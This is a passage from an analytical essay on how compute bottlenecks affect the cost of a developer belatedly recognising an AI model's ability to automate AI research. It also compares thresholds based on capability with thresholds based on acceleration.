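With equal weights on compute and labour, any σ between 0 and 1 gives a loss of software progress between those of the full and partial bottleneck cases. Sceptics borrow a σ of about 0.7 from manufacturing, and at that value a six-month miss loses three to four months of progress. The loss is smaller if compute matters more than labour. With two-thirds of the weight on compute and a σ of 1, it is 0.26 years after six months and 0.48 years after twelve. A σ above 1 would bring the loss closer to that of the no-bottleneck case.

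In interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, according to Forethought. At a λ of 0.6, this implies a weight of about 0.63 on labour, which puts the cost of a missed designation at 0.67 years after six months and 1.3 years after twelve. But the researchers were asked to imagine losing compute, and a fixed stock of compute could limit progress more than their answers suggest when labour increases tenfold.

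### A limited cost can still be large

A bottleneck can stop the cost of a missed designation from compounding, as sceptics argue, but a cost that grows ever more slowly can still be large if the initial speed-up is big enough. If AI multiplies research labour 900-fold, as in Forethought's scenario of full automation, a partial bottleneck allows 2.3 extra years of software progress in six months, compared with 1.8 years from a tenfold increase with no bottleneck. Doubling the delay in the 900-fold case raises the cost by only about 60%, because the developer has by then made most of the easy improvements.

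The harm a year of progress could do depends on what it adds to a model's abilities. Forethought notes that three years of overall progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase and six years to a millionfold one. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase might let a developer run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. On this view, even an acceleration that soon fades could leave a developer with very different systems from those it last assessed.

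However, software progress does not always improve the abilities that matter outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which affect the wider economy. AI could become much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. A lack of data could hold back broad capabilities. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to their own software, whereas advances in biology may need slower, more expensive real-world feedback. A year of software progress would then do less general harm than the measure suggests, though it could still matter a great deal in hacking, where much of the work is also quick to check.

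The measure also gives a year of progress the same weight however quickly it arrives. Cunningham and colleagues expect adjustment costs to rise with the speed of change, since regulators, courts and safety researchers all need time. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one. They add that AI could also speed up safety research, and that defences against hacking might keep pace with attacks. A faster pace is therefore most dangerous where protection depends on slow physical work.

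### Expected cost when nobody knows which case applies

A developer has to decide how hard to look for a missed ability before it knows how tight the bottlenecks are. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance of no bottleneck and a 90% chance of a partial one. The expected cost of a 12-month delay is then:

0.1 × 4.4 + 0.9 × 0.86 = 1.2 years

The unlikely case contributes 0.44 years, or over a third of the total. Its share rises with the delay, from 28% after three months to 44% after 18. The expected cost slightly more than doubles, from 0.59 years to 1.22, when the delay increases from six months to twelve, even though the developer is 90% confident that the cost grows more slowly than that.

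The 10% is only an example, but a figure close to zero is hard to justify. METR researchers don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey on the chance of effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. Respondents weren't asked whether compute limits research, so their answers don't translate directly into a probability of no bottleneck.

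A sceptic could fairly object to basing the decision on the results for long delays, because the formula eventually reaches infinity. If no improved model arrives during the 12 months, the cost with no bottleneck falls to 1.3 years, and this unlikely case contributes only about a fifth of the expected cost. The share also falls to about a fifth if the chance of no bottleneck is 5% instead of 10%. The sceptic can therefore reduce the influence of the unlikely case by showing that models take a long time to improve or by providing strong evidence of a bottleneck, but not merely by saying that a bottleneck is the most likely case.

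In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. His model leaves out experimental compute, though, so better data on running costs would not show how much a shortage of experiments limits the cost of a missed designation.

### When a bottleneck only postpones the cost

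If compute is a complete bottleneck on research, a missed designation has no cost only as long as compute stays fixed. An unrecognised model might supply ten times the labour that the available experiments can use. When new chips arrive, the developer already has the AI researchers to use them.

To include compute growth in the illustration, suppose that σ is 0 and that compute and labour are exactly in balance before AI arrives. Compute then grows 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the world's AI chips. Without AI, the extra chips would not speed up research, because the fixed number of human researchers would limit it. With AI supplying ten times the labour, research would speed up as fast as the chips allow. A six-month delay would therefore lose about four weeks of progress and a twelve-month delay more than three months, so doubling the delay more than triples the loss. This probably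 overstates the effect, since companies also hire more people as they add chips.

Smaller experiments would have the same effect as more chips. If researchers found a way to learn as much from a tenth of the compute, the same AI labour could make software progress four times as fast without new chips or a new model. AI might discover such a method itself, and the developer would have little warning.

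Limited training compute can also delay the benefits of better algorithms. Under Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula for algorithms that depend on scale, undetected research might not improve the models at all until training compute next increases. If efficiency and compute started in balance and compute then doubled, half of the resulting capability could come from the undetected research.

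*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with biological weapons. AI already helps considerably with information and planning, but an attacker would still face practical barriers that current AI does little to lower. Those barriers keep the overall chance of success low however much the planning improves. But automation is eroding them, so Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from these barriers a "monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". The same seems true of compute in AI research, where each delivery of chips loosens the main limit.

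If a shortage of chips delays the harm from a missed designation, the developer can still avoid that harm by recognising the model's ability before the chips arrive and having safeguards ready for the faster research. The danger is greatest when the developer treats the fact that research has not sped up as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### What thresholds based on acceleration leave out

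Some thresholds depend on what a model can do and others on how fast AI progress has become. The difference matters because bottlenecks keep abilities from translating directly into progress.

In the illustration, the same tenfold increase in labour initially makes software progress four times as fast with no bottleneck, twice as fast with a partial one and no faster with a full one. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate and accounts for half of normal progress, overall progress becomes 2.5, 1.5 or 1.0 times as fast. A developer that waited to observe a doubling of overall progress would recognise the ability only if there were no bottleneck. A threshold based on the work the model can do would give the same result in all three cases.

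A threshold based on acceleration gives a reasonable result at first under a full bottleneck, because there is no extra progress to guard against. But if the bottleneck is partial, the developer makes almost a year of extra software progress in 12 months without reaching the threshold. Software progress also slows from twice its original pace to 1.4 times that pace over the year, so the later a developer measures acceleration, the less it will find, even as the extra progress accumulates.

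Measures of progress can also miss efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of training a model from the efficiency of running one, and show that the second could accelerate without the first. If a model needs only a tenth of the compute to run, its benchmark scores don't rise, but the developer can run ten times as many copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's NanoGPT experiment as a sign that this route to acceleration is currently weak.

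Anterola and colleagues nevertheless favour a threshold based on the observed rate of progress. They would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a model breaks it. They argue that today's thresholds differ so much, and rely so heavily on private tests, that outsiders can't easily check whether a company has crossed one. This leaves companies under pressure to match whichever competitor has the weakest rules. A common measure of progress would let auditors compare companies, and each company could still set a stricter threshold.

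For hacking and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm, calculated from the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they would do. They don't attempt this for automated AI research because it has no single path to harm and could make many other risks worse. That is a practical reason to measure progress instead, but this measure can still miss abilities that a bottleneck temporarily hides.

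A precise threshold can also be hard to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an earlier Anthropic threshold defined "dramatic acceleration" numerically, but that the company did not say how it would measure the acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes a version that compared progress with 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had a separate threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. A model might cross that threshold long before overall progress doubled, but a company would still need good tests of research work to notice.

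Anthropic's current rule reduces the problem because it also covers expected doublings, and a forecast could account for chips that are due to arrive. But forecasting leaves more room for judgement, and a developer that underestimates its models' abilities will probably underestimate their future effects too.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving, along with data on compute, training times and tasks that are hard to automate. This would make a hidden ability easier to spot. If AI did much of the research but progress sped up only a little, that would suggest something was limiting progress, and the other data could help show whether that limit was about to ease. Chan and colleagues say current laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies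 must report.

### When late recognition costs little

The sceptic's case is strongest when a bottleneck is tight and likely to last. At a σ of 0.5 with equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour adds two months of software progress during a six-month delay in designation, or about one month of progress overall. A developer that discovers its mistake at that point has lost some preparation time, but it can still put safeguards around the model, test it again and examine any successors.

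Acting too early also has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently, accept that limits on research could delay benefits and that a government might abuse them to favour one company. If a bottleneck has kept an ability from speeding up research, an early designation would impose safeguards before there was much extra progress to protect. A sceptic could reasonably prefer to wait for an observed acceleration and correct the occasional miss afterwards. This preference is an inference, because sceptics mostly argue about whether research will accelerate, not about thresholds.

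One reply is that a tight bottleneck also reduces the burden of an early designation. If more AI labour barely speeds up research, restricting that labour would not slow research much. The developer would still have to pay for monitoring, security and outside reviews, and its staff might have to take back work that AI had been doing, but it would lose little progress. With a loose bottleneck, restrictions would slow research more, but a missed designation would also allow much more progress without safeguards.

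How well a late correction works also depends on what happened during the delay. A developer can protect a model it still controls, but it cannot recover a stolen copy, and it may struggle to find a flaw that one model has passed on to the next. If Anthropic recognised months late that it had crossed its threshold, it might lack the development logs needed to work out what its models had done in the meantime.
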